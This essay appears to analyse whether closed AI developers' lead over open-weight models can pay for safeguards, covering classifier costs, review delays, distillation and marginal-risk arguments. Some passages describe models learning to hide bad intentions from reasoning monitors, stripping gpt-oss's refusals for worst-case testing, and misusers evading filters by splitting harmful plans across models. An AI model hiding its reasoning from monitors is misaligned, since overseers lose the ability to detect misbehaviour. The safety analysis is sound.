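Low prices also let customers try again when a model fails. For the price of one network run with Opus, a customer could pay for about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a cheap model gets a job right once in ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Retrying works well for repairing a program that comes with thorough tests, because the tests can identify the attempt that worked, but not for negotiating with a supplier, where the first bad attempt may do lasting damage. On work that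 a computer can check, safe designs therefore face stronger competition from cheap open-weight models than the lag suggests.

The comparison also depends on how capable the closed model needs to be. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as an agent that rivals Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, so a customer with difficult programming work would get less for the lower price.

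Small closed models can be nearly as cheap as open ones. When CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and token prices to DeepSeek V4-Pro, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. A safe design for cheap, routine work would have to compete with both models, and an agreement that bound only the most capable closed models would still allow GPT-5.4 mini to be sold.

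### Hardware

Most of the lags above apply to people who can use a data centre. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips (H200, B200 and B300). Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, while even an expensive graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes of memory.

A single card of that kind can only run a much smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within a year or less. Epoch's list of work on open models has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that small models remained useful in 2026. The programmer who sometimes chose an open model over Claude Opus 4.6 was using Qwen3.6 27B. Its 27 billion parameters would take up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, which is about what Kimi K3 uses per parameter.

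If the lag on consumer hardware is still about a year, it equals about 14 ECI points at the recent rate of progress. In the thought experiment, where the best closed model scores 159 and the best open-weight model 151, the best model for a home computer would score about 145. A safe design offered over the internet could then score 6 points less than the best open-weight model and still match anything its customers could run at home. That would do little to attract customers who want a home model because they don't want to send their data to anyone.

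To win those customers, the safe design would have to run on the same card, and its safeguards would take up some of the memory. A 24-gigabyte card has room for one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model but not for a second copy to monitor it. The developer would need a smaller monitor or a smaller main model, while a customer without the monitor could use the whole card for the most capable model that fits.

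## How much safety the lead can pay for, and whether it will last

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to add safeguards. Researchers measure the lead in months, but a safeguard may raise running costs by some percentage, lower a benchmark score by a few points or delay a release. Converting all of these effects into months shows how much safety a developer can add before customers would do better with the next-best model.

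### Turning a higher running cost into months

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls so quickly that an expensive design soon becomes affordable. Suppose the cost falls *g*-fold a year, and a safe design costs *k* times as much to run as an ordinary design that does the same work. After *t* years, the cost of running the safe design has fallen by a factor of *g*^*t*. When that factor equals *k*, the safe design costs what the ordinary one cost at the start. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives

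months behind = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*.

Roodman (2026) estimated in Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a design that costs twice as much to run is 12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months behind. If the ordinary design does a job for $1 and the safe one for $2, the safe design will cost $1 in 3.2 months, but by then the ordinary one will cost 50 cents.

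In reverse, the formula shows that a lead of *L* months offsets a running cost *g*^(*L*/12) times as high. A four-month lead, Epoch's cautious average for early 2026, offsets a cost about 2.35 times as high, and a six-month lead offsets one about 3.6 times as high.

These figures assume that when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, it costs as much to use as the closed one did when it was new. Often it costs much less. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks about four months after Opus came out, at $6.12 a task against $15.17. If closed models had followed the 13-fold trend, one as good as Opus 4.6 would by then have cost about $6.45 a task. It would have taken all four months of progress to roughly match GLM-5.2's price, leaving no room for the added cost of safety.

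The economist Tabarrok (2026) was more optimistic about closed developers. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, he argued that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Some closed models do compete on price. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, cost about as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro and had similar ability. But in the GLM-5.2 example, falling costs only keep the closed developer level with open-weight competitors. To pay for safety out of its lead, it has to sell to customers who want more ability than open-weight models offer.

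### How fast costs fall

Epoch's 13-fold figure is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and prices can fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

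The table applies the formula to several rates.

| What the rate describes | Yearly fall in cost | Months lost by doubling the cost | Cost a four-month lead pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that AI has only just reached (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 1.9 | 4.2 times |
| Mathematics (Roodman and Bye) | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 2.7 times |
| Average of five benchmarks (Roodman) | 13-fold | 3.2 | 2.4 times |
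| Games (Roodman and Bye) | 7- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 4.3 | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| A given benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 | 1.7 to 2.2 times |
| Scores that AI reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 5.4 | 1.7 times |

The 13-fold average is safer for planning than the 75-fold rate, even though the faster rate might seem to fit an open-weight model four months behind, which competes at a level that closed models reached only recently. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance and then lose it to competition. If so, part of the early fall in price is lost profit, which a developer can't use to pay for safeguards.

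Even that could be far too high for some customers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared the list prices of AI models with a capability scale fitted to their benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. At that rate, a design that costs twice as much is about 16 months behind, and a four-month lead offsets only a 19% higher cost.

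The two estimates differ so much mainly because Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Epoch's rate suits a customer who will switch to whichever model does the job most cheaply. Zhu's is closer to what a customer sees when comparing the list prices of typical models. Zhu's index does not establish how the cost of a finished task has changed, because Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

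Zhu also found that prices fell in steps. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano came on sale. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A safe design could therefore stay competitive for months and then be undercut by a single release.

The formula also fails for costs that do not fall with the price of AI. A commenter on the article by Roodman and Bye pointed out that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the time of the person who approves it. Suppose an AI agent does a job for $1, and a safe design adds a human check that costs another $1. The formula gives a total of $1 after 3.2 months. But only the AI's share would halve, to 50 cents, so the total would be $1.50. It would stay above $1 unless the person checked less or worked faster.

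### Adding delays and lost ability

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes three burdens of aligning a model. A performance tax is the resulting drop in how well the model does its tasks. A development tax is the resources the developer puts into alignment, including researchers' time, computing and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between training a model and having a version aligned well enough to release.

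Leike prefers to measure a performance tax by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If an aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. He gave a figure of 40% for a model that needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, but his definition gives 30% because the first attempt is not extra. At the 13-fold rate, a 30% tax puts the design about 1.2 months behind.

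This measure works only if more compute can restore the lost performance. A model like Hubinger's STEM AI, which never learns to model human beings, will not become a good negotiator however many attempts it gets. For losses like this, we can instead use the ECI to convert lost ability into time. The frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year, so each point lost equals about 26 days of frontier progress.

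A delay can be compared with the lead directly because both are measured in time. Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, which Clark described, would have a standards body review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The body would be structured like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. A full 30-day wait uses as much of the lead as a 23% increase in running cost. The delay would be shorter if the review ran alongside the developer's own tests. If its researchers kept working during each review, the developer would release every model a month late, rather than fall another month behind with each release.

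If *p* is the number of ECI points a safe design gives up, the total is

months used = delay + 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* + 12 × *p* / 14.

Development taxes count against a safe design's lead indirectly, by delaying its release or raising its price. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so a big developer can spread it over far more customers. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and OpenAI later cut the process to about three. Open-weight developers also have to train their models to be useful assistants, so only the extra work a safe design needs counts against its lead.

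### What safeguards have cost

Safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, have the best-documented running cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version increased computing costs by 23.7%, equal to 30 days of lead at the 13-fold rate. The newer version adds about 1%, or a day and a half.

Most of the saving came from checking less text with the classifier that needs the most computation. Anthropic first tried one that read requests and answers together, but this increased computation by 50%. It then added a much lighter check in front, which reuses calculations the main model has already made and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. Suppose the heavier classifier adds 40% to the computation for each exchange it reads. Reading every exchange would then add 40% to the service's total, but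 reading 2 in every 100 would add only 0.8%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the finished system, reports that its classifiers use a fortieth of the computation needed by the version that read everything.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests. The first version made Claude refuse an extra 38 harmless queries per 10,000, while the newer one refused 5 per 10,000 during a month of real use. Both figures come from Anthropic and may not apply to models with stricter safeguards.

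Claude Fable 5 had stricter safeguards when it came out in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that requests on some topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the rerouted requests were harmless. Suppose Fable 5 could finish 80% of a customer's jobs and Opus 4.8 could finish 60%. If 5% of the jobs went to Opus 4.8, the customer would have one fewer finished job in every 100.

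The average doesn't show how unequally users are affected. Most programmers would hardly notice, while a biologist might have much of a day's work diverted to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Its next Opus model also fell back to Opus 4.8 over security risks less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

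Developers can also reduce the usefulness lost to safeguards by giving vetted specialists a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, but only people in the company's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in security and the life sciences. A specialist who fails the vetting, or doesn't want to go through it, still has a reason to use an open-weight model.

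Hidden safeguards can make users trust a model less, which a refusal rate does not measure. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected to a measure that made Fable 5 less helpful with building frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, argued that ordinary companies now do similar work, and that after any bad answer they would have to wonder whether the safeguard had caused it.

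Filtering dangerous material out of the training data takes very little computation, because the developer does it once, before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing material relevant to biological weapons from the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and they observed no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered model is less useful to people who need the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. They could not get it back by paying for more computing, and giving it only to vetted users would require a second model or further training.

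It is less clear how much performance developers give up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that if developers penalise bad intentions in the reasoning, a model can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training on the reasoning, even if doing so would improve the model. The tax may be close to zero today, but it would rise if someone found a way for models to reason much more efficiently in a form that people can't read.

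### Comparing the costs with the lead

The table converts these penalties into days, using the 13-fold rate and 14 ECI points a year. The one-point loss for readable reasoning is an assumption, because nobody has a firm figure for it.

| Safeguard | Cost | Days of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Newer safety classifiers | About 1% more computing | 1.4 |
| First safety classifiers | 23.7% more computing | 30 |
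| Review before release | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 |
| Readable reasoning | 1 ECI point (assumed) | 26 |
| Second copy of the model that reads everything | Twice the running cost | 99 |

A developer that used the newer classifiers, waited for a full review and kept its model's reasoning readable would lose about 57 days of its lead, or about 86 days if it used the first classifiers instead.

Both packages fit within the four-month average lead over open-weight models. Only the 57-day package fits within the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in November, with only a week to spare. The second copy of the model would use up most of the four months by itself. A developer that chose the 57-day package would have little room for further loss of performance, and its customers would have to accept that an open-weight model might be cheaper for easy work.

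The lead over closed rivals is much shorter. By Epoch's May 2026 scores, Google took the ECI record in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI after 23 days. OpenAI held it for 70 days, then Google retook it and lost it again after 14. These leads averaged about 36 days, too short for either package. Only one developer can hold the record at a time, so most have no lead to use for safety.

Leike warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers could easily switch to a cheaper service. At the 13-fold rate, 10% equals about 14 days, which is as long as Google last held the lead. Nagle and Yue's data suggest that customers are more loyal than Leike expected. But a company that switches suppliers to get a better model will probably consider other closed models too, so the 36 days are the more relevant margin for most commercial products.

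A developer might have more room than these totals suggest, because it may already have some of the safeguards in place. Fable 5 took the ECI record with classifiers already running, so the time Anthropic spent building them did not stop it from taking the lead. Only further safeguards would have to come out of that lead. Savings elsewhere can also offset the cost of safeguards. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. If a developer with the same saving added safeguards as expensive as the first classifiers, customers would still pay about 7% less than before.

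A developer can accept a much larger tax when a model does not have to win customers. Leike's example is an AI system that does alignment research for its own developer. Suppose the computing for that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would make it 11 times as expensive, or only 11% of the development cost. The same tax would put a product on the market more than 11 months behind. Leike thought even a tax of 10 or 100 times might be acceptable for such research in some circumstances. Delay would matter more than the added cost, because safety research has to keep pace with AI progress.

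### Distillation from closed models

A closed developer helps its competitors whenever it sells access to its best model. They can send the model thousands of questions and train their own models on the answers, which is far cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers independently. This is difficult to stop completely because requests for training data can look like ordinary use.

In summer 2026, the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Claude Fable 5. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's scores, which were good on general tests and bad on hacking tests, fit the accusation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain much less about hacking than about general programming. A model trained on those answers should therefore be weaker at hacking.

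Other explanations fit the same scores. Clark thought Kimi K3's weaknesses suggested that Moonshot had tuned it for popular benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was also far behind on work that the classifiers allow. It trailed the best closed model by 38 points at converting programs into another language, compared with 31 points on security puzzles. If distillation were the main cause of uneven scores, the larger gap should have been in security.

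Moonshot also had little time to train on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, but the government's order kept it off the market for much of that month, so it was available for only about three weeks before Kimi K3. That might have been enough time for a final round of training on Fable's answers, but probably not to build the whole model around them. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. The public evidence shows that distillation could have helped Kimi K3, but not how much.

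According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation attempts. They can refuse these requests or pass them to Opus 4.8, in which case anyone collecting training data would get the weaker model's answers. Like other classifiers, these can make mistakes, so they may add to the safety tax for honest customers who send many similar requests.

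Even a safe closed model can strengthen its less safe rivals through distillation. In the earlier thought experiment, closed developers agree to sell only a safe design that scores 153, and the best open-weight model scores 151. Suppose an open-weight developer trains its model on the safe design's answers and gains 1.5 points. The safe design's lead then falls from 2 points to 0.5 points, which is about two weeks of progress. The developer can leave the safe design's refusals out of the training data, so the open-weight model need not learn them. Distillation also doesn't copy safeguards that work outside the model, such as a monitor.

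If open-weight developers depend on distillation, a closed developer would also lose less of its lead by delaying a release. If an open-weight developer can't improve until the next closed model comes out, a 30-day review delays both, so the closed model's lead stays the same. If half of the open-weight developer's progress depends on closed models' answers, the closed developer might lose about 15 days of lead instead of 30. It would still lose the full 30 days against a closed rival that makes its own progress and has no review to wait for.

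### Holding models back

The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model private. Anthropic came close with Mythos 5, which it first offered only to a small group of companies that defend networks or run essential infrastructure. The public could buy Fable 5, the same underlying model, so outsiders could still learn from its answers on most subjects. Anthropic mainly held back the model's full ability in hacking and other sensitive areas. This makes those abilities harder for open-weight developers to copy, but Anthropic gives up some sales to specialists.

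A developer that releases nothing keeps more of its lead but earns no money from it. It can still use the model to speed up its own research, or to help with safety work, where competition matters less. But customers can't choose a safe design that nobody sells, so their best alternative to an open-weight model remains whatever closed models are already on the market.

Open-weight developers can also withhold a new model's weights while they sell access to it. Moonshot did this for more than a week with both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Delays this short add little to a lead of four months.

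The risk of misuse has not stopped Z.ai from publishing its strongest models. By October 2026, its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Epoch also found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was therefore an obvious candidate if Z.ai was ever going to withhold a model's weights over hacking.

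Longer delays before developers publish weights would lower the open-weight frontier but might not make it easier for safe designs to compete. Suppose Moonshot sold access to its next model for six months before publishing the weights. People who run AI on their own machines would have to wait, so the open-weight baseline would be lower for them. Everyone else could use the model through Moonshot's service, so safe designs would have to compete with it as a closed model from the first day.

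### Chip controls

Governments can also slow open-weight developers by limiting their access to chips. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have rented advanced American chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

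Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Since the lag grows between releases, longer intervals would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If an open-weight model is 64 days behind at release and the next one arrives six months later, the average lag is 64 + 91 = 155 days. If the next one takes a year, the average is about 246 days. At the 13-fold rate, the average lead would then offset about 5.6 times the running cost instead of 3 times.

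That calculation leaves out other developers, who may release something better in the meantime. It also assumes that the rule cuts off the supply. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers had already moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. According to The Decoder, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips despite earlier export controls.

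Chinese chips are not yet an adequate replacement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites. Closed developers' needs are also growing quickly, and Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was increasing fourfold a year. If better models continue to need that much more computing, a Chinese developer with a fixed supply of chips would fall further behind each year unless it found ways to train more efficiently.

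Chip controls would have much less effect on open-weight developers outside China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, was about six months behind the closed frontier. If Chinese releases stopped, people could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded until American ones overtook them. If American open-weight developers then stayed six months behind, a safe design could cost about 3.6 times as much to run as an ordinary closed model and still compete with open-weight models. This assumes that the open-weight models would be no cheaper than closed models had been six months earlier.

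## Whether safeguards still matter when an open model can do the same

Many of the safeguards that use up a developer's lead are meant to stop people misusing its model. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, those safeguards may seem pointless, because a fraudster whom Claude refuses to help can download a model that will help him.

This reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that a model or decision adds. Absolute risk is its total risk, including harm people could do without it. A closed model without safeguards could be very dangerous in absolute terms but add little marginal risk if people could do the same harm with an open model.

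### What an open release adds

The idea of marginal risk is older than its use in AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) notes that European transport regulators have a similar principle, called GAMAB, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The influential paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about germs that might cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A study that shows only that the model can provide this information does not show that releasing the model made anyone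 less safe.

Their framework adapts a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
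5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was automatically finding security flaws in software. Attackers had long done this with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders used the same tools to find flaws first. The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and judged the marginal risk low.

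The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed before open image models, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 of them. But users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. Many such models could run on a phone or laptop. The researchers judged this marginal risk considerable and hard to defend against.

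When they applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

The answers can go out of date. The low rating for finding flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox is a reason to recheck that assumption. The framework also leaves out the benefits of a release, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

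### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made one of the most thorough attempts to measure how much risk an open release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the model they had deliberately made more dangerous, because attackers can do the same to any open-weight model. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

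OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests, which almost eliminated its refusals without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

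OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests addressing two questions. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both questions was no.

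The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. Extra training in hacking hardly helped. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on the hacking tests, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

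Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing their model, gpt-oss, might add a little biological risk. The study may overstate how much gpt-oss added, because they fine-tuned only that model and the other open-weight models would probably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning. The study may also understate what a real attacker could do, since the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

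### The question turned round

Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add to a world that already has closed ones. As open models improved, people began to ask the reverse: what do safeguards on a closed model achieve if an open model without them exists? Several AI companies now have safety policies that allow for this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found the reasoning unusual, and doubted that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

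*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine, 4% with the best open-weight model and 5% with a new closed model that has no safeguards. The closed model adds 4 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but only 1 over the post-AI baseline. Once an open-weight model also reaches 5%, the closed model adds nothing over the post-AI baseline, although the novice is five times as likely to succeed as with a search engine.

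Better open models raise the performance a safe design needs, and they also seem to reduce the safeguards it needs. In the thought experiment from earlier sections, the safe design scores 153 on the ECI and the best open-weight model scores 151. If a new open-weight model scores 155, the safe design has to gain 2 points to keep up. Its developer could also argue that the design no longer needs safeguards on any capability the new model has. Removing safeguards might be the easiest way to gain those 2 points, so the developer has a commercial reason to find the argument convincing.

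The argument needs four premises:

1. An unguarded open-weight model can already do what the closed model's safeguards prevent.
2. The people whom the safeguards stop know about the open-weight model.
3. They can switch to it cheaply.
4. They would gain nothing from using the closed model as well.

If all four are true, removing the safeguards would not increase misuse. The last three are the conditions in GovAI's brief, which rates awareness and easy switching as questionable, and rates it as unlikely that combining models brings no gain.

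The first premise is easier to check for an open-weight rival than for a closed one. Williams and colleagues warned that a company may misjudge a competitor's model because it can't see all of that model's safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it. But the test has to cover the misuse in question, because a model such as Kimi K3 can be much further behind at hacking than its general ranking suggests.

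### Whether misusers switch

The best evidence about awareness and switching comes from criminals' own conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and read several thousand closely. They later added a sample that ran to 10 July 2026.

After late 2024, forum members complained that ways of getting round the safeguards on mainstream chatbots were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Many turned to sharing methods for offline open models, which don't change once downloaded. But those models were generally much less useful, as well as slow and expensive to run. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards were making large-scale misuse harder for novices.

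The forum posts reveal little about governments or organised gangs, and successful criminals may not share their methods there. The sample ended 17 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so it can't show whether criminals found the strongest open models of late 2026 more useful. Much of what forum members wanted from AI was ordinary programming help, which safeguards are not designed to block.

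Switching to an open model is probably easiest for the people who can do the most damage. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so other people only have to download it. But they expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models take expertise and expensive hardware to run.

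In late December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked its closed chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Open image models and specialised websites had offered this for years. If safeguards did not matter when an open model could do the same, Grok's weak safeguards should have made little difference.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that over 24 hours in early January, Grok posted about 6,700 images an hour that a researcher identified as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". TechSpot reported that the other leading websites averaged 79 such images an hour. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days.

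These counts leave out images that people made privately with open models, so they can't show how many of Grok's images people would have made anyway. But Grok posted about 85 times as many images per hour as the other sites, which would be surprising if everyone who wanted such images had already been making them elsewhere. Many people seem to have made them because the tool was in an app they already used.

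### Using several models together

The fourth premise is the weakest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banning a growing number of users who appeared to rely on several AI models. In one case, a propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

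Safeguards on a strong closed model still matter even if an unguarded open-weight model can do much of a harmful job alone. An attacker can benefit from combining the two when each has something the other lacks. For example, the attacker could ask the closed model to solve a difficult programming problem that looks innocent, then have the open-weight model put the answer to harmful use. If the closed model's developer removed its safeguards, the attacker could use the stronger model for the harmful steps too.

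People who combine models can also get past a filter that looks only for harmful requests, by asking the safeguarded model for only the harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan. The developer might do better to monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time than to refuse more individual requests.

### When only some people switch

The number of attacks that a closed model's safeguards prevent can depend heavily on who switches to an open-weight model. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to use a closed model to carry out a cyberattack, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. With a model's help, 5% of attackers succeed, so without the safeguards there would be 50 successful attacks a year. An open-weight model without safeguards is just as useful to attackers, and anyone who is stopped and doesn't switch to it gives up.

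If 40% of the blocked attackers switch, 360 use the open-weight model, in addition to the 100 who get past the closed model's safeguards. Together they carry out 460 × 5% = 23 successful attacks, 27 fewer than there would be without the safeguards.

That assumes the people who switch are typical. Suppose instead that the 1,000 are 100 skilled attackers, who succeed 32% of the time, and 900 novices, who succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 5%. The safeguards stop 90% of each group. All 90 skilled attackers who are stopped switch, but only 270 of the 810 novices do. The share who switch is still 40%, but the safeguards now prevent only about 11 attacks.

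| Who switches to the open-weight model | Successful attacks | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 45 |
| 40%, with a typical mix of skills | 23 | 27 |
| 40%, including every skilled attacker | 39 | 11 |
| Everyone | 50 | 0 |

The argument is completely right only in the last row. The row above it best fits the evidence that novices find switching harder, and there the safeguards still prevent about a fifth of the attacks. That could easily justify classifiers that add 1% to the cost of computing, but it might not justify a second copy of the model that doubles the cost.

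The open-weight model may also be less useful than the closed one. If the safeguards stop *B* typical attackers, a share *s* of them switch, and their chances of success are *c* with the closed model and *o* with the open-weight one, then

attacks prevented = *B* × (*c* − *s* × *o*).

With *o* at 4% instead of 5%, the safeguards prevent 900 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 9 attacks even if everyone switches.

The example also keeps the number of would-be attackers at 1,000 whether or not the closed model has safeguards. The Grok case suggests that more people may try when a popular product makes misuse easy, in which case the safeguards would prevent more harm than the table shows.

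### What open models cannot yet do

Even if all four premises hold, the argument applies only to what open-weight models can already do. If the best closed model scores 159 and the best open-weight model scores 151, nobody can get the closed model's extra abilities by switching to the open one. In July 2026, for instance, the best closed models could produce the most serious kind of exploit in ExploitBench and Kimi K3 could not, so removing the closed models' safeguards would have given attackers an ability they could not get by downloading an open-weight model.

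The argument that a safeguard is pointless because an open model can do the same doesn't apply to a new ability until open-weight models catch up. They took roughly five months to approach Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. During that time, they gave Anthropic no reason to relax its safeguards on advanced hacking, and defenders could find and repair flaws. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if it is useful for only a few months.

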